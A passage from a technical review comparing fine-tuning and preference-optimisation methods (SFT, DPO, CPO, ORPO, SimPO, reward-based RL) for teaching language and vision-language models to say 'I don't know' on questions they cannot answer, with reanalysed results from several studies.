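1. They ran SFT on half of the questions. The target was one of the model's own correct answers if the question was known, and the refusal if it was unknown.
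2. They sampled new responses from this SFT model on the other half and used them to build answer pairs for known questions and refusal pairs for unknown ones.
3. They trained the SFT model on these pairs with DPO for one pass, at a β of 0.1, and added a small SFT loss on the chosen response.

They compared this with a prompt that asked the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know, and with SFT alone. They also trained a reward model on the same kind of pairs and used it in two ways. In best-of-10, the SFT model gives ten responses and the reward model picks one. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. The TriviaQA test had 11,313 questions, of which 45.05% were known.

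| Method | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Truthful rate | Truthful rate on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 61.47% |
| SFT | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 69.92% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 66.51% |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 67.95% |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 65.21% |

SFT raised the truthful rate, but the model lost almost a quarter of the correct answers it had given under prompting. DPO recovered all of them but gave up some justified refusals. Best-of-10 did slightly better than DPO without further training of the SFT model, though it needs ten responses to every question.

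DPO scored below SFT on Natural Questions, probably mainly because only 24.65% of the questions were known to the model. DPO gained 5.0 points over SFT in correct answers but lost 8.4 points in justified refusals. If Natural Questions had the same share of known questions as TriviaQA, and the gains and losses scaled with the numbers of known and unknown questions, DPO would be about 3 points ahead, almost exactly its lead on TriviaQA. So DPO made the model more willing to answer on both tests, but this improved the score only where the model knew enough of the answers.

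### Did DPO improve discrimination?

After SFT, the model refused 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones, which gives a d′ of 1.18. After DPO, it refused 70% of the unknown questions. Cheng and colleagues report fewer false refusals after DPO than after SFT, but the results tables have no figure for DPO.

The other figures set bounds on how many known questions the DPO model refused. Unknown questions made up 54.95% of the test. The model refused unknown questions amounting to 38.59% of the test and answered the remaining 16.36%. Some of those answers could be correct, because a question with nine correct samples out of ten still counts as unknown, but the number is not known. The more of them were correct, the fewer of the model's correct answers came from known questions, and the more known questions it must have refused. The table assumes that the model is right whenever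 it answers a known question.

| | Known questions refused | Wrong answers, share of all questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43% | 6.0% | 1.18 |
| DPO, if none of its answers to unknown questions were correct | 13% | 16.4% | 1.67 |
| DPO, if they were as accurate as after SFT (32% correct) | 24% | 11.2% | 1.23 |
| DPO, if it refused as many known questions as SFT | 43% | 2.9% | 0.71 |

The last row would require 82% of the answers to unknown questions to be correct, which is unlikely. The third row is the most plausible, and its d′ is nearly the same as SFT's. On that estimate, DPO mostly moved the model's threshold for refusing, as the formulas in the previous section suggest. SFT had made the model refuse too often on TriviaQA, so moving the threshold back raised the truthful rate, but it also nearly doubled the number of wrong answers. However, the DPO model discriminated better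 than the SFT model if fewer than about 36% of its answers to unknown questions were correct.

The way the pairs were built may explain the push towards answering. The SFT model already refused most unknown questions, so it produced few wrong answers to use as rejected samples. A known question needed only one correct sample to yield an answer pair. Answer pairs may therefore have outnumbered refusal pairs, but Cheng and colleagues do not give the proportions.

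### Why they added an SFT loss

With DPO alone, the model sometimes failed to produce the refusal sentence properly. This sentence was the chosen response in refusal pairs and the rejected one in answer pairs, so training raised its probability on some questions and lowered it on others. Cheng and colleagues added an SFT loss to DPO and tried several weights for it at two knowledge thresholds.

| Weight of the SFT loss | Truthful rate, threshold 10 out of 10 | Truthful rate, threshold 5 out of 10 |
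|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO alone) | 66.14% | 74.28% |
| 0.01 | 77.89% | 72.39% |
| 0.1 | 76.68% | 72.06% |
| 0.5 | 75.55% | 72.31% |
| 1.0 | 75.72% | 72.08% |

At the strict threshold, DPO alone scored slightly below prompting. Some of this gap may be an artefact of scoring. A response counted as a refusal only if it contained the fixed sentence, so a garbled refusal would have counted as a wrong answer. At the lower threshold, the model reproduced the sentence reliably, and adding the SFT loss lowered the score by about two points. The SFT loss therefore fixed a specific failure but did not improve results in general.

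### Thresholds, model size and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues used SFT, not DPO, for their remaining ablations. The truthful rate rose with the threshold because justified refusals increased by more than correct answers fell. They also trained a single model on the labels from every threshold, with a confidence level in front of each question. A user can make this model more or less cautious by changing that level. At each threshold, it had a higher truthful rate than a model trained for that threshold alone.

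The truthful rate after SFT rose with model size, from 74.75% at 7B to 75.35% at 13B and 80.55% at 70B. False refusals fell from 19.24% of all questions at 7B to 10.78% at 70B, while wrong answers rose from 6.00% to 8.66%. These figures do not isolate the ability to tell known questions from unknown ones, because each model has its own labels and the larger models know more of the answers. The 70B checkpoint with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many known questions, so Cheng and colleagues used the final checkpoint.

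Training Llama 2 7B on another model's labels reduced its ability to tell known from unknown questions by less than the lower truthful rate suggests. The refusal rates give a d′, which measures this ability, of 1.18 with the model's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. With Mistral's labels, it refused 92% of unknown questions and 61% of known ones, so it was much more cautious than with its own labels but almost as selective. This suggests that the model could learn much of the same information from another model's labels as from its own, perhaps because different models tend to find the same questions hard.

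### Refusal when the model can consult documents

A system that answers from retrieved documents should refuse only if neither its memory nor the documents hold the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* sorts questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions into four groups, according to whether the model's memory holds the answer and whether the documents do. An answer counts as in memory if the model gets ten out of ten samples right without documents. GPT-4o judges whether the three retrieved passages contain or imply the answer. On 100 examples, its judgements matched human annotations 93% of the time, against 76% for simple text matching.

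| Model knows the answer | Passages supply it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given with the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

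Training used 10,000 pairs and combined DPO, an SFT loss on the chosen response, and a classifier that predicts a question's group. The starting models had already been fine-tuned to answer from unreliable documents, and they rarely or never refused. The share of questions that the models answered correctly or justifiably refused rose from 46.2% to 64.1% for Llama 2 7B, from 51.6% to 64.8% for Llama 2 13B, and from 46.1% to 65.5% for Llama 3 8B.

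The published scores for Llama 2 7B are enough to work out both refusal rates and d′. About 66% of the test questions were answerable from memory or from the passages.

| Training | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions answered correctly | Truthful rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the same data | 80.7% | 56% | 37.4% | 52.2% | 0.72 |
| The same SFT, with three examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 16% | 63.1% | 59.7% | 1.08 |
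| Full method | 65.0% | 21% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 1.19 |
| Full method, with no wrong answers among the rejected responses | 38.5% | 5% | 68.5% | 58.2% | 1.37 |

The full method tells the two kinds of question apart much better than plain SFT, which is stronger evidence for DPO than the TriviaQA experiment provides. But adding three worked examples to the SFT model's prompt closes most of the gap. SFT had evidently given the model a fairly good basis for telling the questions apart, but by default the model refused far too often.

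The last row is the most direct test of using hallucinations as rejected samples. When the researchers removed the wrong answers, the only rejected response left for an unanswerable question was the correct answer. The model then refused far fewer questions of both kinds, and its truthful rate fell by 6 points, but d′ rose to 1.37. That rise may be noise, since each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers removed only one of the two types of wrong answer, d′ stayed at about 1.2. The rejected wrong answers seem to have made the model more willing to refuse without making it more selective.

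DPO without the SFT loss failed here too, more severely than on TriviaQA. The model refused only 3.5% of unanswerable questions, and its truthful rate fell to 37.1%, below where it started. *Divide-Then-Align* attributes this to DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the rejected response instead of raising that of the chosen one. Removing the classifier lowered performance by only one point.

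The truthful rate depended heavily on how the researchers labelled the questions. It was 58.9% when they labelled a question unanswerable whenever the passages lacked the answer, but 45.8% when they based the labels only on the model's memory, because that taught the model to refuse questions that the passages answered. The number of pairs mattered less above a certain point, and performance declined between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs. Raising the proportion of unanswerable questions in the training set helped up to about 0.7, above which the model refused too much.

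### Supervised training without rejected responses

Since SFT already teaches refusal, better SFT targets might achieve what DPO does. Yang and colleagues tried several kinds of target on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with the chat versions of Llama 2. The simplest gives each question one label, as Cheng and colleagues do. A second adds the model's confidence, as a percentage or in words, to its answers to known questions. A third preserves how often the model is right, which a single label discards. It keeps all ten sampled answers to a question and replaces only the wrong ones with refusals, so a question that the model gets right seven times in ten yields seven answers and three refusals.

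They combine prudence and over-conservativeness into an honesty score:

honesty = ½ · (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that refuses every question or none scores 0.5, so the score rewards selective refusal. Yang and colleagues found that prompting was not enough and that their SFT methods raised honesty with little loss of general helpfulness. They trained models only with forms of SFT, so they did not compare it with DPO.

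SFT also has trouble teaching a model to refuse questions when its wrong answers draw on real associations with the subject of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares these questions with ones whose wrong answers lack such associations. The researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions of the latter kind, and the training set also included 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The model then refused 82% of new questions of the kind it was trained to refuse, but only 28% of those whose wrong answers drew on real associations. Training directly on questions with real associations raised refusals of that kind to only 33%. The paper attributes this to the model's internal states for these questions, which are too varied for it to learn one pattern of refusal. DPO would face the same obstacle, because it works with the same internal states.

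### Rewarding abstention directly

Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers, refusals and wrong answers separately, so it doesn't need pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with a reward above the group's average. Refusals become more likely when a group contains only refusals and wrong answers. If the group also contains correct answers, those are reinforced most, and refusals may become less likely.

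These rewards match the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues at a confidence target of 0.5, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. A reward of 0.5 for refusing raises this target to 0.75, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.25. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a question-answering test with retrieved web pages, follow this pattern. As the reward for refusing rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, the share of questions the model refused rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

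Wei and colleagues also compared their method with DPO on the same model and test. For iterative DPO, they built new preference pairs after each round of training.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 57.5% | 13.0% | 29.5% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 52.9% | 13.2% | 33.9% |
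| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

A single round of DPO had little effect. Three rounds removed about a third of the wrong answers and gave slightly more correct answers than TruthRL, but a fourth round reversed part of the gain. Using fresh preference pairs in each round therefore seems to explain a good part of reinforcement learning's advantage, since reinforcement learning always trains on the model's current responses.

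However, this was a weak test of refusal pairs. Wei and colleagues made a refusal pair only if all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong, so there may have been few such pairs. For every other question, they paired a correct answer as chosen with a wrong one as rejected. They used no answer pairs, and their DPO loss lacked the SFT term that both earlier studies had found they needed.

TruthRL reduces wrong answers by teaching models to refuse selectively. On average across four tests without retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The result depended on how well answers were graded during training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model judge with a simple rule, the trained model refused nearly everything.

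*KARL* compares the same approaches on Natural Questions without documents, again with Llama 3.1 8B. For DPO, it adapts the method of *Rejection Improves Reliability*, using pairs based on repeated sampling. For SFT, it uses *R-Tuning* (2023), which trains a model to express uncertainty on questions outside its knowledge.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
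| Prompting | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 57% |
| DPO | 28.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 41% |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |

DPO reduced wrong answers by 15 points, but correct answers fell in the same proportion, as they would if the model had refused questions at random. It is also possible that the refusals were selective and DPO made the model less accurate at the same time. DPO did better with Qwen 2.5 7B, where accuracy on answered questions rose from 34% to 44% and correct answers did not fall. These results are baselines in a paper that promotes another method, so DPO may not have been tuned as carefully as it could have been.

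KARL gave more correct answers than DPO and refused more questions, so its refusals must have been better placed or its answers more accurate. It samples eight responses to each question. If at least one is correct, refusals get the same penalty as wrong answers. If none is, refusals earn +1. The label for a question therefore changes as the model learns, whereas a preference dataset fixes it in advance. With groups of four responses, the model more often missed answers it could have found, and correct answers fell to 32.2%.

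Training has two stages, to keep the model from learning early on to refuse every question. In the first stage, only correct answers are rewarded on half of the data. When this rule applied to all of the data, the model stopped refusing entirely and did not start again in the second stage, because there were no refusals left to reinforce. Training without the first stage gave 36.0% correct answers and 50.0% refusals. The training data also had to include hard questions. After training on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, the model refused only 0.5% of test questions.

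Other recent designs also adjust the reward for refusing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, estimates the model's chance *p* of answering each question correctly before training. A refusal then earns 1 − *p*, ignoring a scaling factor and a penalty that varies by batch, so refusing earns 0.8 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. *TIAR* (2026) adapts to each question's difficulty during training and needs no manual setting for risk. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests fixed rewards of different sizes and reports that moderate values reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

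### CPO, ORPO and SimPO on refusal pairs

Few, if any, text-only experiments seem to train on refusal pairs with CPO, ORPO or SimPO. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reviews methods for teaching abstention, and the studies it lists under preference optimisation all use DPO. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares DPO, CPO and ORPO, but on questions about images.

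For text models, the closest evidence on CPO and ORPO comes from DPO with an added SFT loss, because all three train directly on the chosen response. In the TriviaQA experiment, an SFT loss with a weight of 1.0 gave a truthful rate of 75.72%, between plain SFT at 74.75% and the best DPO setting at 77.89%. This fits the expectation that a strong likelihood term pulls the result towards SFT. It is only weak evidence about dropping the reference model, since DPO keeps it whatever the weight of the SFT loss. SimPO has neither a reference model nor a likelihood term, so it may fail as DPO did twice without an SFT loss. However, SimPO's per-token averaging and margin could change the outcome in either direction.

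## Experiments that compare the objectives on vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and respond in text. Three groups of researchers have trained such models to refuse, and each compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and either CPO or SimPO on the same data. These are the most direct comparisons of the objectives for teaching refusal. They test the prediction that changing the objective but not the preference pairs mainly affects how often a model refuses.

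### Questions that need knowledge beyond the image

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* uses clear images and tests whether the model knows a relevant fact, such as the country in which a pictured place lies. The questions come from InfoSeek, a collection about specific and often obscure subjects. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to remove questions that had unclear images or imprecise answers, or that needed no outside knowledge. They then asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model, each remaining question ten times and counted the question as known if at least seven responses were correct. The resulting dataset, Visual-Idk, has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, and about 60% of them are known.

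Each known question became an answer pair, and each unknown question became a refusal pair. The rejected response in a refusal pair was the model's most confident wrong answer. This choice should limit the squeezing effect at the start of training.

The researchers trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. They ran SFT for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO, CPO and ORPO for three passes each at 1 × 10⁻⁶. According to the paper, the DPO, CPO and ORPO runs started from the SFT model. The researchers do not report β for DPO and CPO or λ for ORPO.

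Each model then answered the test questions twice. The first time, the prompt contained only the image and the question. The second time, it also contained an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, and two worked examples, one with a correct answer and one with a refusal. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

| Model and training | Correct, no instruction | Justified refusals, no instruction | Truthful rate, no instruction | Correct, with instruction | Justified refusals, with instruction | Truthful rate, with instruction |
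|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 |
| 7B, SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 |
| 7B, DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 |
| 7B, CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| 7B, ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 |
| 13B, before training | 49.9 | 4.3 | 54.2 | 49.6 | 19.8 | 69.4 |
| 13B, SFT | 34.4 | 39.1 | 73.5 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 67.3 |
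| 13B, DPO | 50.2 | 6.7 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 21.4 | 71.1 |
| 13B, CPO | 44.9 | 19.0 | 63.9 | 43.7 | 30.3 | 74.0 |
| 13B, ORPO | 45.8 | 20.4 | 66.2 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 76.6 |

The paper concludes that preference optimisation balances answering and refusing better than SFT does. Measured by truthful rate, whether it beats SFT depends on the prompt. Without the instruction, SFT leads ORPO, the best of the preference methods, by about 7 points at both sizes. With the instruction, ORPO leads SFT by 9 points at 13B, and CPO leads SFT by 3 points at 7B.

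The abstract reports an improvement from 57.9% to 67.3%. These are the 7B model's results before and after CPO training, both with the instruction and examples in the prompt. Adding that prompt raised the untrained model from 47.6% to 57.9%, a slightly larger gain than the training produced.

### Why the ranking depends on the prompt

The reversal makes sense if the objectives differ mainly in how much they increase a model's tendency to refuse. Unknown questions make up 40% of the test, so dividing the justified refusals by 0.4 gives the share of unknown questions that each model refused. Without the instruction, the untrained 13B model refuses only 11% of unknown questions, so it needs a large increase. SFT raises that share to 98% and scores best.

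With the instruction, the untrained model already refuses about half of the unknown questions. SFT raises this to 99.5%, but correct answers fall from 49.6% to 27.5%. ORPO raises it to 85%, and correct answers fall only to 42.7%. ORPO may therefore have done better because it pushed the model less strongly towards refusing. A shorter or gentler SFT run might have done as well, but the researchers did not try one.

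The methods can also be compared fairly by giving each the prompt that suits it better. At 7B, SFT scores 67.1% without the instruction and CPO scores 67.3% with it. This is a tie, since sampling error alone is nearly a point on 3,000 questions, although CPO gives more correct answers and SFT refuses more often. At 13B, ORPO's best score is 3 points above SFT's.

The paper does not separate false refusals from wrong answers to known questions, so d′ cannot be calculated from its results. The results do show that the refusals were selective. Without the instruction, ORPO raised the 7B model's refusals of unknown questions from 4.5% to 35% with no loss of correct answers. If the model had refused known questions at the same rate, it would have lost about a third of its correct answers.

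But prompting was just as selective. At 13B, adding the instruction and examples raised refusals of unknown questions from 11% to 50% before any training, while correct answers fell by only 0.3 points. With ORPO and no instruction, refusals reached 51% and correct answers fell by 4 points. Much of the information needed to refuse selectively was apparently already in the model.

### An odd result for DPO

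DPO's scores are close to those of the untrained model in most settings. At 13B, the two differ by no more than 3 points on any measure. The main exception is the 7B model without the instruction, where correct answers rose by 6 points.

If DPO started from the SFT model, it cut refusals of unknown questions from 82% to 14% at 7B without the instruction. That is a surprisingly large drop, since DPO reduced them only from 84% to 70% in the trivia experiment of Cheng and colleagues. Part of the drop might be due to most preference pairs favouring an answer over a refusal, as 60% of the Visual-Idk questions were known.

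ORPO's result is harder to explain this way. Most of its training signal usually comes from SFT on the chosen responses, and here the model would have just been trained on those same responses with SFT, after which it refused 82% of unknown questions. Yet the ORPO model refused 35%. Both results would make more sense if the preference runs had started from the original LLaVA model. A low learning rate would then account for much of the gap between the preference methods and SFT.

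The version of CPO used is also slightly uncertain, because the paper gives no formula and cites an article on co-packaged optics, which shares the abbreviation. The paper describes CPO as keeping the model close to the chosen responses, which suggests the usual version with a likelihood term.

### Transfer tests

The researchers also tested the trained 7B models, without further training, on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. They used the same sampling method to label questions as known or unknown and chose equal numbers of each. They gave all models the instruction and examples.

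| Training | Correct | Justified refusals | Truthful rate | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 25.8% | 56.1% | 52% |
| SFT | 24.0% | 35.5% | 59.5% | 71% |
| DPO | 33.9% | 26.2% | 60.1% | 52% |
| CPO | 26.8% | 35.8% | 62.6% | 72% |
| ORPO | 28.1% | 35.7% | 63.8% | 71% |

This comparison is the study's best evidence that the objective affects more than the overall tendency to refuse. SFT, CPO and ORPO refused almost the same share of unknown questions, but ORPO gave 4 points more correct answers than SFT, and CPO gave 3 points more. The CPO and ORPO models either refused fewer known questions or answered more accurately. However, their training also used rejected responses and made three passes over the data, while SFT used no rejected responses and made one pass, so the advantage may not come from the objective itself.

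Two further tests measured only how often the models refused. The first used photographs from VizWiz, taken by blind people, that were too blurred or obscured for the question to be answered. With the instruction, the untrained model already refused about 84% of these questions. SFT raised this to 95.6%, while DPO lowered it to 82.8%. The second test used PMC-VQA, which asks about medical images, and CPO had the highest refusal rate, at 93.9%.

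The paper treats every refusal on these two sets as truthful. This is reasonable for an unreadable photograph, but the medical questions have answers, and the researchers assumed that LLaVA could not answer them reliably. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both sets, so neither test can show that a model trained with CPO refuses only the medical questions it cannot answer.

### The probability of a refusal

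A model might answer "I don't know" whatever the question, or because it detects that it lacks the answer. To distinguish these cases, the researchers forced the 7B model to produce the refusal for known and unknown questions and measured the refusal's average log-probability per token before and after ORPO.

| Questions | Before training | After ORPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
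| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 | +0.17 |

Training made the refusal more likely for both kinds of question, and somewhat more so for unknown ones. If the refusal were five tokens long, it would have been about 1.5 times as likely on an unknown question as on a known one before training, and 1.9 times afterwards. The paper also reports perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale.

The gap does not prove, as the paper claims it does, that the model has internalised its knowledge boundaries. Most of the increase was common to both kinds of question, and more than half of the final gap existed before training. The widening from 0.08 to 0.13 is consistent with slightly better discrimination, but the paper does not report how much the underlying values vary between questions. Such an average is also weak evidence about individual decisions, because a model's choice between answering and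 refusing usually depends on its first few tokens.

### Questions that the image cannot answer

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, studied questions that no model could settle from the image. Their benchmark has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, of four kinds:

- questions that need outside context, such as what event some dogs in formal dress are attending;
- questions with a false premise, such as why pepperoni and mushrooms go well together on a pizza that has neither;
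- subjective or philosophical questions, such as whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging;
- vague questions, such as one about "the thing" in a busy scene.

Large models wrote the questions. To keep the test hard, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. Across 28 models, the average refusal rate was 21.3%. When they added noise to the images, five models generally refused less often, even though less of the image was visible.

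They then trained three models on 10,000 preference pairs. Half of the pairs had a refusal as the chosen response and an attempted answer as the rejected one. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had polished the refusals so that they explained why the question was unanswerable. The other half, included to prevent excessive refusal, came from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to vision-language models' responses. The rejected answers came from several larger models, whereas those in Visual-Idk came from the model being trained.

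Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They trained three models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 MoHoBench questions about 176 images that had not appeared in training. They ran the test with and without an instruction to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused without the instruction.

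| Study and model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.9% | 98.9% | 83.0% | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B | 13.1% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues, InternVL2.5-2B | 14.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 83.0% |
| Suresh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |
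| Suresh and colleagues, InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Suresh and colleagues, InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |

SFT and ORPO gave high refusal rates in every run, from 84% to 99%. DPO's rates ranged from 31% to 97%, and SimPO's from 20% to nearly 100%. After SimPO training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused almost every question in one study and only 39% in the other, although both studies drew their tests from the same benchmark.

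Here too, an instruction often raised refusals as much as training did. In Suresh and colleagues' test, the instruction alone raised refusal rates to between 41% and 65%. These rates were higher than after SimPO without the instruction for all three models, and higher than after DPO for the two InternVL models. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 percentage points for the InternVL models and raised them by 15 for Qwen.

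### Responses that refuse and answer at once

A high refusal rate can include responses that don't really refuse. Suresh and colleagues marked a response as mixed if it contained both refusal language and a substantive attempt to answer. One response by a DPO-trained model in *MoHoBench* nearly fits this definition. Asked about the dogs in formal dress, the model suggested an artistic or studio photograph, denied that the dogs were at a real event, and then said more context would help.

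The table shows the share of mixed responses without the instruction.

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| SFT | 27.9% | 17.1% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 2.1% | 1.0% | 24.1% |
| ORPO | 33.2% | 13.4% | 22.3% |
| SimPO | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The judge, another language model, gave each response one main label, either an attempted answer or a type of refusal, and separately marked whether the response mixed the two. A mixed response can therefore count towards the refusal rate. ORPO's 83.9% refusal rate on InternVL3-2B included many such responses. Based on the published counts, this model refused between 51% and 67% of the questions without also trying to answer them.

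Mixed responses became common whenever training greatly raised the refusal rate, regardless of the objective. SFT uses no rejected responses but still produced many mixed ones, so mixed responses are not a side effect of penalising wrong answers.

The wording of the chosen responses may be responsible. Under the *MoHoBench* guidelines, refusals were supposed to include an explanation and could include background information where useful. Suresh and colleagues' training questions cover the same four categories, and if the target responses followed similar guidelines, a model could easily learn to add more text after refusing. The text experiments used fixed one-sentence refusals, which make this less likely.

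When Suresh and colleagues excluded mixed responses, the main increases in refusal remained. For ORPO on InternVL3-2B, the increase was 64.5 points instead of 70. The instruction reduced the ORPO model's mixed responses from 33.2% to 16.3% but slightly raised the SFT version's.

### What the controls can show

Every question in *MoHoBench* is unanswerable by design, so Suresh and colleagues added two controls to detect indiscriminate refusal.

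For the first, they asked each trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 images, and no model ever refused. This shows that the models don't refuse every request that includes an image. But describing a picture is about the easiest request such a model can receive, and it is very different from a MoHoBench question.

The second control was MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On 650 of these, accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The questions are hard, but most are multiple choice, a format that encourages picking an option.

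Neither control includes free-form questions that resemble the unanswerable ones but can be answered from the image, such as what colour a small object in the background is. The models most prone to refusing too much would wrongly refuse questions like these. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The gap matters because a model could learn to recognise unanswerable questions by their style, without checking whether the image contains the evidence. MoHoBench questions average 17 words, about twice the length of those in an earlier dataset of visual questions, and models wrote them to fit four definitions. In Zhu and colleagues' training data, the pairs that favour answering came from a separate dataset, so their questions could differ in style.

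Some of the refusals may also be undesirable. Subjective or philosophical questions make up a quarter of the test Zhu and colleagues gave their trained models, and about a third of the one Suresh and colleagues used. Someone who asks whether a giraffe evokes loneliness may want a thoughtful answer, and giving one is not really hallucination. Before training, the models in Suresh and colleagues' test refused only 1% to 6% of these questions, compared with 28% to 71% of those with a false premise. Some of the increase in refusals after training could therefore come from models declining to give opinions.

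Suresh and colleagues also raised refusals without training. They took the average difference between a model's internal states on questions it had refused and on questions it had answered, and added that difference to the model's internal state. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 points across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels had no such effect in the conditions where they were tested.

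### The objective, the likelihood term or the tuning

ORPO may have been as consistent as SFT because its loss includes a likelihood term. DPO and SimPO have no such term, so they can reduce their loss by making the attempted answer less likely, which does not necessarily make the model refuse.

*MoHoBench* provides further evidence for this in its helpfulness scores, which GPT-4o assigned on a scale of 1 to 10. A refusal could score well if it explained the problem and gave useful context.

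| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.48 | 7.04 | 6.85 | 6.88 | 5.60 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.97 | 6.97 | 3.72 | 6.84 | not tested |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 5.68 | 6.91 | 4.69 | 6.74 | 4.59 |

SFT and ORPO scored about 7 on all three models, probably because they taught the models to reproduce the polished refusals. DPO scored much lower on the two InternVL models, even though it made them refuse about 90% or more of the questions. The likelihood term in SFT and ORPO seems to have affected how the models refused at least as much as whether they refused. A high refusal rate is possible without that term, since DPO reached 96.9% on InternVL2.5-8B.

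Tuning probably explains much of the remaining difference. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, half that for DPO and its relatives, and a twentieth for SimPO, and trained each for one pass over the data. With these settings, ORPO behaved much like SFT, as expected from its formula. On Visual-Idk, ORPO had a tenth of SFT's learning rate and produced far fewer refusals. These results are consistent with an effect of learning rate, although the studies also differ in their models and data.

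Suresh and colleagues report no learning rates, numbers of passes or values of β, but their MMMU results suggest why SimPO did so little. After SimPO, only 2 to 8 of the 650 answers per model changed from right to wrong or the reverse, compared with 29 to 51 after ORPO and 38 to 70 after SFT. SimPO barely changed the models, so it is more likely that the training run was too weak than that the loss pushes in the wrong direction.

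A low learning rate may have had this effect if Suresh and colleagues used a method such as LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate than full training. They may have done so because the graphics card they list has 48 GB of memory, too little for ordinary training of all the weights in a 7B model. If they also adopted the very low rate that had worked for SimPO in *MoHoBench*, the models would have learned little.

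The DPO runs probably used smaller batches or some other memory-saving setting. DPO needs a reference model, so it should use at least as much memory as ORPO or SimPO under the same settings, but the recorded memory use for Qwen is 26.4 GB with DPO and 48.2 GB with each of the others. The gap is similar for the InternVL models, where the different settings may partly explain DPO's low refusal rates.

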